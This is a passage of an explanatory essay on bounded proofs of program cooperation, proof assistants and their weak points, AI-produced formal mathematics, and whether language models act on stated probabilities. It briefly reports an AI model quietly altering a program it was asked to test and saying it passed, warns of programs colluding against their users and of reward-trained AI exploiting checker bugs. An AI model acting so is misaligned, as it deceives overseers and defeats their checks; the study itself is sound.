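Critch avoids this with a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Write □_k φ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate". Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that □_k p(k) implies p(k). Then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. (The full theorem allows other length limits in place of k, as long as they grow fast enough.) The proof of p(k) can be short because it reasons about all values of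 k together instead of reproducing the search, and writing down one particular k takes only about log k characters.

Two different programs also cooperate under this theorem if each cooperates whenever it proves that the other does and both have large enough limits. Different designers can write the programs in different programming languages.

The theorem also partly answers the objection about the car that stops searching after a million characters. With a high enough limit, the car can find a spurious proof, but the theorem doesn't show whether a million characters is enough.

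In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists as an open question how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ that is k symbols long. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would, in Levine's words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". To apply Critch's theorem to actual programs, someone still has to establish a condition Levine calls internal domination for a particular proof system and way of coding proofs as numbers. Roughly, the system itself must be able to prove that the search limit outgrows the proofs it has to cover. A repaired version of the cooperation argument could then give a specific threshold for k. As a first step, Levine suggests running bounded searches in a weak system for two given programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

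Levine also cites Duclaux and colleagues, who checked this kind of cooperation in the proof assistant Lean. They use one concrete system, PA with two extra symbols for "cooperate" and "defect", and measure a proof's length by its number of symbols. Critch's argument assumed that if a statement has a proof of length ℓ, the system can prove that such a proof exists in a length proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a bound that is a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is some power of log k, and any power of log k is eventually smaller than k.

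"Eventually" may require a very large k. Even if the proof in question had only log₂ k symbols and there were no other overhead, the sixteenth power of log₂ k would stay below k only once k exceeded about 3 × 10^32. No computer could search through all proofs of that length. The true threshold may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper limit, but Duclaux and colleagues prove only that a threshold exists and don't calculate it. Their work therefore removes an assumption for one system without establishing how large a budget is needed. Their programs also don't run their searches, and the Lean proofs instead establish what the programs would do.

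They also settle a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open: what happens when FairBot_k, which defects unless it proves cooperation, meets a program that cooperates unless it proves defection. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns every proof in the system into another proof of the same length. The two programs therefore choose opposite actions. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it is the one that defects, for every k.

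Other match-ups remain undecided because they depend on proving that a search fails. Suppose a program looks for a proof that its opponent is one particular other program, and cooperates if it finds none. Against FairBot_k this search fails, so the program always cooperates. But to prove this, FairBot_k must show, within its own limit of k symbols, that a search of the same length finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that if such a proof existed, PA could also prove in about k symbols that none of its proofs up to roughly length k ends in a contradiction. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If FairBot_k can prove that the search fails, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, FairBot_k defects while the other program cooperates. Even whether two bounded copies of PrudentBot cooperate depends on this open problem.

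Whether programs should cooperate depends on what they are doing. Levine warns that programs that can read each other may collude against the people they work for, and Duclaux and colleagues are thinking of AI systems meant to check one another. In their experiments with eight programs, each program received only partial information about its opponent, and cooperated if the probability that the opponent was cooperative was high enough. In one setting, that probability had to be at least 80%. When the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. These figures assume that the short proofs of failed searches don't exist. If they do, full cooperation still appears when programs have enough information about each other, but there is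 no single sharp threshold.

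## What does a machine-checked proof let a system rely on?

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results about FairBot in Lean, a proof assistant, so anyone who doubts a result can run Lean on the file instead of following the argument. The archive program could check its successor's proofs the same way. How much it could then rely on the successor's commands depends on what the check doesn't cover.

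### A finder and a checker

One multiplication confirms that 8,633 = 89 × 97, no matter how long it took to find the factors or who suggested them. A proof assistant checks proofs in the same way. A person, a search routine or an AI system proposes a proof, and a much smaller program, called the kernel, accepts or rejects it.

In Lean, a statement describes a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that kind. A proof of "A and B" is a pair consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that swaps the two halves of a pair. The kernel checks it like this:

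1. The input is a pair whose first half proves A and whose second half proves B.
2. The function puts the second half first, so the output is a proof of B followed by a proof of A.
3. Such a pair is a proof of "B and A", as the statement requires, so the kernel accepts.

If the function returned the pair unchanged, the kernel would get "A and B" at step 3 and reject the proof.

For longer proofs, people use tactics, which are programs that build these functions for them. A faulty tactic may waste time, but the kernel will still reject any wrong function it builds. The same protection applies to language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. *BrokenMath*, a test of such models, addresses their tendency to write convincing but flawed proofs of false statements that users give them. Expert mathematicians then have to find the flaws by hand. A kernel checks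 every step, so it rejects a flawed proof however convincing it sounds.

### Programs that arrive with proofs

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, of Carnegie Mellon University, applied this idea to deciding which programs a computer should run. They called their method proof-carrying code. The host computer publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants it to run a program must attach a proof that the program obeys the policy.

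Suppose the policy lets a program read only memory cells 1000 to 1099, and the program reads cell 1000 + i.

1. The host goes through the program and writes down what would make each read safe. Here, i must always be a whole number from 0 to 99.
2. The attached proof has to establish this condition. For example, the program may set i to the remainder when some positive whole number is divided by 100, which always lies in that range.
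3. The host checks the proof against the condition it wrote down, and runs the program only if the proof is correct.

The host works out the condition that must be proved from the code it received, so a supplier gains nothing by attaching a proof about some other program. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer establishes the condition and the host refuses to run the program, or the altered program is still safe.

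Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application needs. The host checked each proof once, in one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further safety checks.

This would also help the archive program, which would otherwise have to check every decision its successor made. One proof about the successor's whole program covers all those decisions, although it may be much harder to find. Such a proof covers only what the policy mentions. For example, a packet filter that throws away every message still passes, because it reads no forbidden memory.

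### Faults in the checker and the axioms

The most direct way for a checked proof to be wrong is for the checker to have a fault. In 2026, Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel criticised the idea that formal proofs would make AI-written code trustworthy, in an article titled both *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* and *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*. They point out that the developers of Agda, another proof assistant, keep a public list of bugs that each let a user prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement at all. When they wrote, the list had 74 closed entries and 9 open ones.

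The software around a kernel can fail too. In the proof assistant Isabelle, people write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't written yet, and the command that builds a finished project should reject it. Makarius (2026) told users in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* that the December 2025 release did not reject it by default, because of a confusion between two options. A new release replaced that one in January.

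A kernel can also work perfectly but start from a false axiom. Lean normally settles a calculation by the kernel's own rules, but a user can have it compile the calculation and run it as machine code, which is faster. Lean then adds an axiom that says, in effect, that the compiled code gave the right answer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case where this axiom was false. The security company had found a fault in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If the requested piece starts at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

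The kernel had made no mistake. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem, and it would have exposed the trick, because this theorem depended on an axiom besides the three standard ones. Lean's developers finished fixing the problem five days after the report.

Dougherty and von Hippel's other example is ACL2, a proof assistant with a "trust me" setting that lets users bring in outside code. With the setting on, they proved that 1 + 1 = 3. They argue that even if no colleague would do this, a proof may come from an AI system that cheats to earn its reward. Developers who train a system by rewarding every proof the checker accepts also reward it for finding flaws in the checker, so a rare bug that no honest user would ever meet becomes a real risk.

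A commenter on the article thought it too pessimistic. The commenter wrote that Lean's kernel had no known holes, and that the weak points around it, such as code that runs while Lean reads a file, remained only because closing them had not been a priority. Lean now also has a tool called the comparator, intended to withstand proofs written to deceive. The commenter seems right about the checker, because users can run the same proof through a second kernel written by different people, and a false proof would then have to exploit a fault in both. The case for trusting the axioms is a little different, because a system like Lean's can't prove its own soundness, but mathematicians have used equivalent axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

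### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A second kernel does not help if the formal statement is not the one the user meant. Levine imagines a mathematician using a tool that takes assumptions and an inequality and returns either a machine-checkable proof or "unknown". The mathematician gets a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the one they meant.

Levine doesn't give a particular inequality, but suppose the mathematician wants to know that x + 1/x is at least 2 for every positive number x. The usual proof multiplies by x and rearranges, which leaves (x − 1)² ≥ 0. If x stands for a positive *whole* number in the formal version, there is an easier proof. When x is 1, the sum is exactly 2, and when x is 2 or more, x alone is at least 2. The kernel correctly accepts this proof. The mathematician then uses the theorem for x = 0.9, which it doesn't cover.

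In this case the conclusion happens to hold for 0.9 as well. If the mathematician had asked whether x² is at least x, the whole-number version would again be easy to prove, but the intended version would be false, since 0.9² is 0.81. Writing assumptions that contradict each other is an even worse mistake, because the tool can then prove any statement, as with the impossible suppositions in the five-and-ten problem.

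A theorem may take only one line to state, but a program's specification, the formal statement of what the program is supposed to do, can be long, and somebody has to get it right. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made this objection in 1979 in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They predicted that formal verification would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics, partly because real programs keep changing and their specifications are complex.

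AI systems can also go wrong by changing the program they were asked to check. Dougherty and von Hippel gave an early version of Google's Gemini model a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked for a test of it. The model quietly corrected the program, tested its own version, and reported that the program had passed. Proofs can have the same problem, because verifying a Python program in Lean requires translating it first, and the proof is about the translation. A proof that the translation behaves like the original may also assume that the program always finishes, when the user was worried that it might not.

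### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington published a study of how often such gaps matter in practice. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems that had machine-checked proofs of correctness. A distributed system spreads its work over several computers, which must stay in agreement even when messages arrive late or out of order. Designers often get the rules for this wrong, which makes such systems good candidates for proof.

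Fonseca and colleagues read the code and tested it, looking especially at the assumptions behind the proofs. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| The verified rules for keeping the computers in agreement | 0 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers, and others gave users wrong results. The researchers also looked for bugs in the proved code and found none, which is the best argument for verification. The proofs established what they were meant to, but they relied on unproved assumptions, such as that the connecting code would read back from disk what it had written there.

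The study covers only three systems, all built by researchers, so it can't show how often verified systems fail. It is more useful as a guide to where to look for bugs. The team built tests aimed at the boundaries of the verified parts, and these tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. So proof doesn't replace testing, but it can reduce the amount of code that needs testing.

### What AI systems had proved by October 2026

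Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties, because a theorem doesn't have to match the behavior of a real disk or network. AI systems have also made the most progress with formal proof in mathematics.

The largest example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project, planned to last several years, to write a proof in Lean. In August 2026, according to the AI company Anthropic, dozens of copies of its model Claude finished a Lean proof in 11 days. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, and a researcher occasionally told them what to do next.

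The proof has about 13 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, without a break, would take five months, but nobody has to read it to believe the theorem. Lean accepted the proof, which uses only the three standard axioms, and the comparator confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. The statement is short and involves only whole numbers and powers, so it leaves little room for a mistake like the one about x + 1/x. The false proof from Trail of Bits also had the right statement, but it can be told apart from this one by its list of axioms.

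The proof is less useful for other purposes. According to Anthropic's technical account, most of it is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

Claude was translating a theorem that people had already proved, but AI systems have also produced new results with formal proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude produced a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, and that a Lean version passes the comparator. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results from an unreleased version of its model Astra. The company estimated that finding them cost roughly $2,000. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model turned each one into a formal proof in Lean.

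Other results have come without such a check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents attempts at ten research problems and notes that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI also announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjectured limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model's proof showed that the number of pairs can grow at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some positive δ, without giving a value. Will Sawin, who had proved the impossibility result about mathematical probabilities with Demski, then showed that δ can be 0.014. A mathematician who can sharpen a proof has presumably understood it, but few people can do this, and they work slowly compared with the models.

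### The 722 manuscripts

The difference in speed became obvious on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model at once. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

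OpenAI included Lean proofs for many of the results, but not all. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

The warning came true a day later. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. A kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, so the two later papers could not have built on it.

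Experts had read only a small part of the collection, so the three withdrawals out of 722 can't be treated as an error rate. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

Someone who wants to use one of these results should therefore check whether it has a Lean proof. If it does, they need to read the statement and its definitions and check the axioms. If it doesn't, they have a long argument from a source that is often right, and they can give the result a probability, as they would for any unproved statement. Neither method establishes whether the result is new or interesting.

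### Proofs about what an AI system will do

If AI systems can find proofs on this scale, people could demand proofs about the systems' own behaviour. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for hardware that runs code only if it comes with a proof that it meets set requirements, which is proof-carrying code on a larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a general scheme with three parts. A world model describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The proof may show only that the chance of harm is below some limit. As with Lean, nobody has to trust the system that finds the proof.

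Critics answer that the world model is the weak part, because the proof covers only the model, which may not match the world where the harm happens. Suppose an AI system drives a car at 20 metres per second and must stop within 30 metres. A car moving at v metres per second that slows by a metres per second each second needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The model assumes that a is 8, as on a good dry road, so the car needs 400/16 = 25 metres, and the system can prove that it will stop in time. On a wet road where a is only 4, the proof about the model is still correct, but the car needs 50 metres and hits whatever is in front of it.

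A more cautious model could let a be anything from 1 to 8, and a proof in that model would also cover the wet road. But the car must then be able to stop within 30 metres when a is 1, which limits its speed to about 7.7 metres a second, or 28 kilometres an hour, even in perfect weather. Even this model may not cover smooth ice, where a may be less than 1. Dougherty and von Hippel describe the same difficulty in software. A proof that holds however the hardware behaves is stronger, but what people want to prove often depends on the hardware behaving in a particular way.

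A computer chip can depart from its model even though engineers design it to follow exact rules. In an attack called RowHammer, a program rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows that the program has no permission to write to. The usual model of memory doesn't allow for this, so a program can corrupt another program's data despite a correct proof that it never accesses that data.

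Dougherty and von Hippel nevertheless work on formal proof for AI security. They mostly hope for tougher checkers and better ways of finding out what users want to specify. That approach is reasonable for questions about code, such as whether a program can send a file to an address that is not on a list, because the model closely matches the real system and people can test the places where it differs. It is much less promising for a requirement such as "this system will not harm anyone", because nobody has an accurate model or a formal statement of it.

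## Do language models act on the logical truths they can state?

A kernel can confirm that a language model's proof is correct, but it doesn't check whether the model's other answers agree with one another or with what the model does next. Researchers have to test this by experiment.

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. No step goes through the model's earlier answers and adds what follows from them, so the model has no built-in deductive closure. It reaches a conclusion if its weights already link the question to the answer, or if it writes out steps that lead there, because those steps become part of the text it works from. Either way, the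 calculation starts from the wording of the question, so logically equivalent questions can get different answers.

### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed on questions that needed "B is A". They called this the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of models that had learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but often couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Larger models had the same problem.

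A likely cause is that training on this fact makes the mother's name more probable after the actor's, but not vice versa. The factoring program's first table had a similar defect because it stored each equation only under its factors.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the phrase "B is A" can mislead, because reversing a sentence doesn't always give a valid conclusion. For example, "every square is a rectangle" doesn't imply that every rectangle is a square. A fair test of reversal has to ask for the inverse relation, such as "child of" for "mother of".

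*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested another possible explanation, that models haven't learned which relations are inverses of each other. It used facts from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, which let the researchers control what the models saw. They concluded that the failures came from the order of the names in the training text, not from a poor grasp of inverse relations. When the text included both orders, the models did almost equally well in both directions. The study's main weakness is that its data differs greatly from the web text used to train commercial models.

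The 2023 failure rates are weak evidence of how often the models of 2026 fail. Well-known facts probably appear in both orders in their training data, and a model with a search tool can look up the rest. A model could also search as the factoring program did, naming actors one at a time and recalling each one's mother until it found a match. These are reasons to expect fewer failures, but only new tests could show how many remain.

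### Answers that contradict one another

Contradictions between probabilities are easy to measure because logic determines how some probabilities must be related. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used the Dutch book argument to test models for such contradictions. They gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges (a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise), which combine into 14 events. Each model gave the probability of each event in a separate session. A program then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers.

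In one especially incoherent set of answers, a small fall had a probability of 40%, a small rise 38.33%, and "a small fall or a small rise" 81.67%. The first two add up to 78.33%. A bettor could buy a £1 ticket on each, sell a £1 ticket on the combined event, and gain 3.34p whatever the stock did. That is about 1.1p for each £1 staked.

The average guaranteed profit per £1 ranged from about 0.2p against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to about 20p against Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between, so the newest and strongest models were not the most coherent. The models' accuracy varied much less, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. A forecaster can still be perfectly coherent but inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow.

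Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked about all 14 events at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. Adding the remark "I had coffee this morning, by the way" to the separate questions raised the profit, and some other irrelevant remarks raised it much more. One of the largest increases came from a comment that the user's gut feeling was around 70%. Even advice to count past returns in each range and adjust from there made the answers less coherent. The study's main limits are that it covers only stock returns and that it tested these variations on a single model.

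Some contradictions appear only when a model has to infer something that the question leaves out. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on problems of this kind. In one problem, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and each source is either careful or careless. The records imply these probabilities:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| One source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful | 25.8% |
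| The plant will close, if the Gazette is careful | 11.4% |
| The plant will close, if the Gazette is careless | 37.4% |

The overall chance that the plant will close must therefore be 0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4%, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared a model's direct estimate of the chance of closure with the figure implied by its other answers. A model could pass this test even if every probability it gave was wrong, as long as its answers were consistent with each other.

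GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, did worst, with an average gap equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near 50%. All seven models were nearly perfect on the simpler problems that supplied every number, and did worst on problems that linked several claims and used words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

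Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Gemini's gaps also varied, but around nonzero values, so asking again wouldn't remove them.

In another problem, 300 batteries came from two production lines, and technicians had charged some slowly and some fast. Potash asked DeepSeek V4-Pro how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if charged slowly, whichever line it came from. When asked separately, the model gave the correct share of batteries from each line and the correct success rate for slow charging on each, which together imply 60.5%. But its direct answer was 67.35%, the success rate among the batteries actually charged slowly. That rate is too high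 because most of those batteries came from the line where slow charging worked better.

Potash's comparisons rest on only 95 problems, and the estimates of lasting contradictions are rough because they come from just 57 of them. The models also didn't all use the same reasoning setting. But in every model, the answers that conflicted most with its other answers tended to be furthest from the truth. Users can therefore treat a large conflict as a warning about an answer, even when nobody knows the truth.

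Models do much worse on a stricter test. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks four inequalities that link a model's estimates before and after it accepts another statement. No model satisfied all four in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject area. But the test counts even a tiny violation as a failure, so the result shows that exact coherence is rare, though the contradictions may be small.

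In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely when they adjusted their probabilities in response to evidence. The models they tested had been trained only to predict text, so the finding may not hold for models trained further to be assistants.

### Describing a strategy without following it

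A model may also describe the right method and then do something else, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this gap with a game in which the player tries to get the highest total reward from 50 button presses. Each button gives random rewards with its own average. A good method is to score each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if the player has rarely pressed it, and press the one with the highest score. The bonus keeps the player from settling too early on a button that merely did well at first.

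Google's Gemma 2 models wrote correct reasoning 87% of the time. But even then, 64% of their actions were greedy, meaning they chose the button with the best results so far. The largest model had 27 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the models normally had only 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) for both reasoning and action. The percentages therefore don't show how a frontier model of 2026 would behave.

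Later work finds this kind of gap in other games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models earned less than they could have by making the best response to their own beliefs about the game. The researchers estimated some of these beliefs from patterns inside the models, and a critic could object that those patterns don't control the models' choices. But the models also earned less than they could have by acting on the beliefs they had stated.

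A low score in a longer task is harder to interpret, because the model may not have understood the situation. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) addresses this by comparing the model with a program that receives the same observations and updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem. The comparison would be unfair if the program had extra information, because the model could then lose even if it used everything it knew.

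### Does the stated probability explain the choice?

A model that gives a patient a 30% chance of heart disease and then decides not to diagnose it may or may not have based that decision on the 30%. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions that a reported probability must meet to count as the belief behind a choice.

1. The probability must contain all the information about the outcome that the model used in choosing. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of a disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the choice used information that the 30% left out.
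2. The choices must change consistently with the probability. As the stated chance of disease rises, the model must shift towards actions that are better when the disease is present.

Both conditions are necessary. A program that reported random probabilities and took random actions would meet the first but not the second. Neither condition requires researchers to know how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model meets both, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some nearly rational agent that really holds the reported belief.

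The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each. The models gave a probability in one conversation and, in another, made the diagnosis, ruled it out or declined to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the failure, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and from the probability and the model's action together. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. So GPT-5's stated probabilities left out only a little of the information behind its choices.

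The second condition held clearly in nine combinations and failed clearly in one, Llama 4 Scout on a task about children with fever. The other six results were compatible with the condition but too weak to confirm it. Yamin and colleagues warn that passing both tests doesn't prove a model holds the belief, since a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its probabilities and still pass. They also found that models whose choices matched their stated probabilities well didn't necessarily give coherent probabilities.

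Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used newer models and more kinds of decision. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how social science experiments turned out. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers used a model's answers to some of the questions to infer a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers.

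For the most capable models, these predictions put the cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. When researchers asked one of the best models directly for a probability, its answer had over 90% of the predictive power they got from all its other answers combined.

The researchers also described the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above one third, told it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that would gain two points or lose one. An agent that maximises its expected score should use the same threshold of one third each time. The weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the question mentioned a bet, but this effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models the researchers compared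 in detail. The study covers only single decisions, so a model could do well in it and still fail to act on its beliefs in a long task.

### What reasoning, tools and training improve

When a model writes a correct algorithm but doesn't follow it, the most direct remedy is to have another program, an interpreter, run the algorithm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some commercial chatbots do this. The interpreter has the same role as the short piece of code that would have let the Tortoise's program draw its conclusion. This remedy works only for methods that the model can write as a program, and the model still has to call the interpreter.

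Models sometimes recognise that they need a tool but don't use it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested this on tasks that were impossible without one. It counted how often a model correctly judged that it needed a tool but failed to use it properly, and subtracted how often the reverse happened. The difference was about 43 percentage points for one version of Qwen3-235B and about 2 for a version that reasons before answering. This is a large improvement, but a model that made both kinds of mistake equally often could also score near zero.

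Written reasoning also helped the Gemma 2 models in the button experiment. With ten buttons, all three models tried about a quarter of them when they answered directly. With written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones tried 65%.

More reasoning doesn't always help. In Potash's tests, the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used nearly 17,000 and ranked third. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared each model's answers to different wordings of the same question. The wording that led to longer reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers. Similarly, GPT-5's average gap between stated probabilities and choices was nearly the same at minimal and high reasoning effort. Reasoning seems to help most when it makes a model take a step it would otherwise skip, and even a long answer may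 leave out a necessary step.

Further training gives smaller gains in the one direct comparison with figures. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a version of the button test with three buttons. When the reasoning of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct was correct, the model chose the right button 41.6% of the time, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing. PaperGuide-7B, a model of the same size trained to read research papers efficiently, did so 50.3% of the time, but it reasoned correctly on only 16.5% of steps. Schmied and colleagues also narrowed the gap by rewarding their models for good results, though the models still explored too little.

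### Retrieval, inference or no belief at all

These failures may occur because the model cannot retrieve something it has learned, because it fails to draw a conclusion from what it has learned, or because its answer does not express a belief.

The reversal curse looks like a retrieval failure. The model can state the fact in one direction, and training on both orders lets it answer in the other direction. DeepSeek's mistake about the batteries is better described as an inference failure, since the model could produce every number it needed but didn't combine them when asked for the result.

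GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts are harder to classify. The model can give coherent probabilities when it is given all 14 questions together, which suggests that it doesn't consider the related events when the questions are separate. Parikh's account of belief allows for this, because an agent may never draw a conclusion if nothing prompts it to. But the model might instead have no settled view of the stock and choose numbers that fit the others on the page. The effect of the remark about coffee supports this reading. The model's answers weren't random, though, since 95% of them were identical when Andrews and Sarkar asked the same question five times.

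*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that incoherent answers alone can't show whether a model's beliefs break the laws of probability or the questions fail to bring out what it believes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore includes a test of whether a model gives the same probability to two descriptions of one event. A model that fails this test may have attached its probability to a description rather than to the event, and that probability would then be a poor guide to what the model will do when the same event is described differently.

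Smolin and Wilder's results count against the view that language models have no beliefs, at least if having a belief means behaving as the belief predicts. For the strongest models, one number predicts many different answers, including some in areas the researchers hadn't used to fit their prediction rule. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all this and still refuse to call the number a belief. The sceptic has a better case for weaker models, whose stated probabilities predict their choices less well.

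Even when a model seems to have a belief, it may form that belief only as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. So a probability from one conversation may not be the one that guides a decision in another, and to learn why a model made a particular choice, it is better to ask in the same conversation. But the model can then adjust its answer to fit the choice it has already made. Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations to keep each answer from influencing the other.
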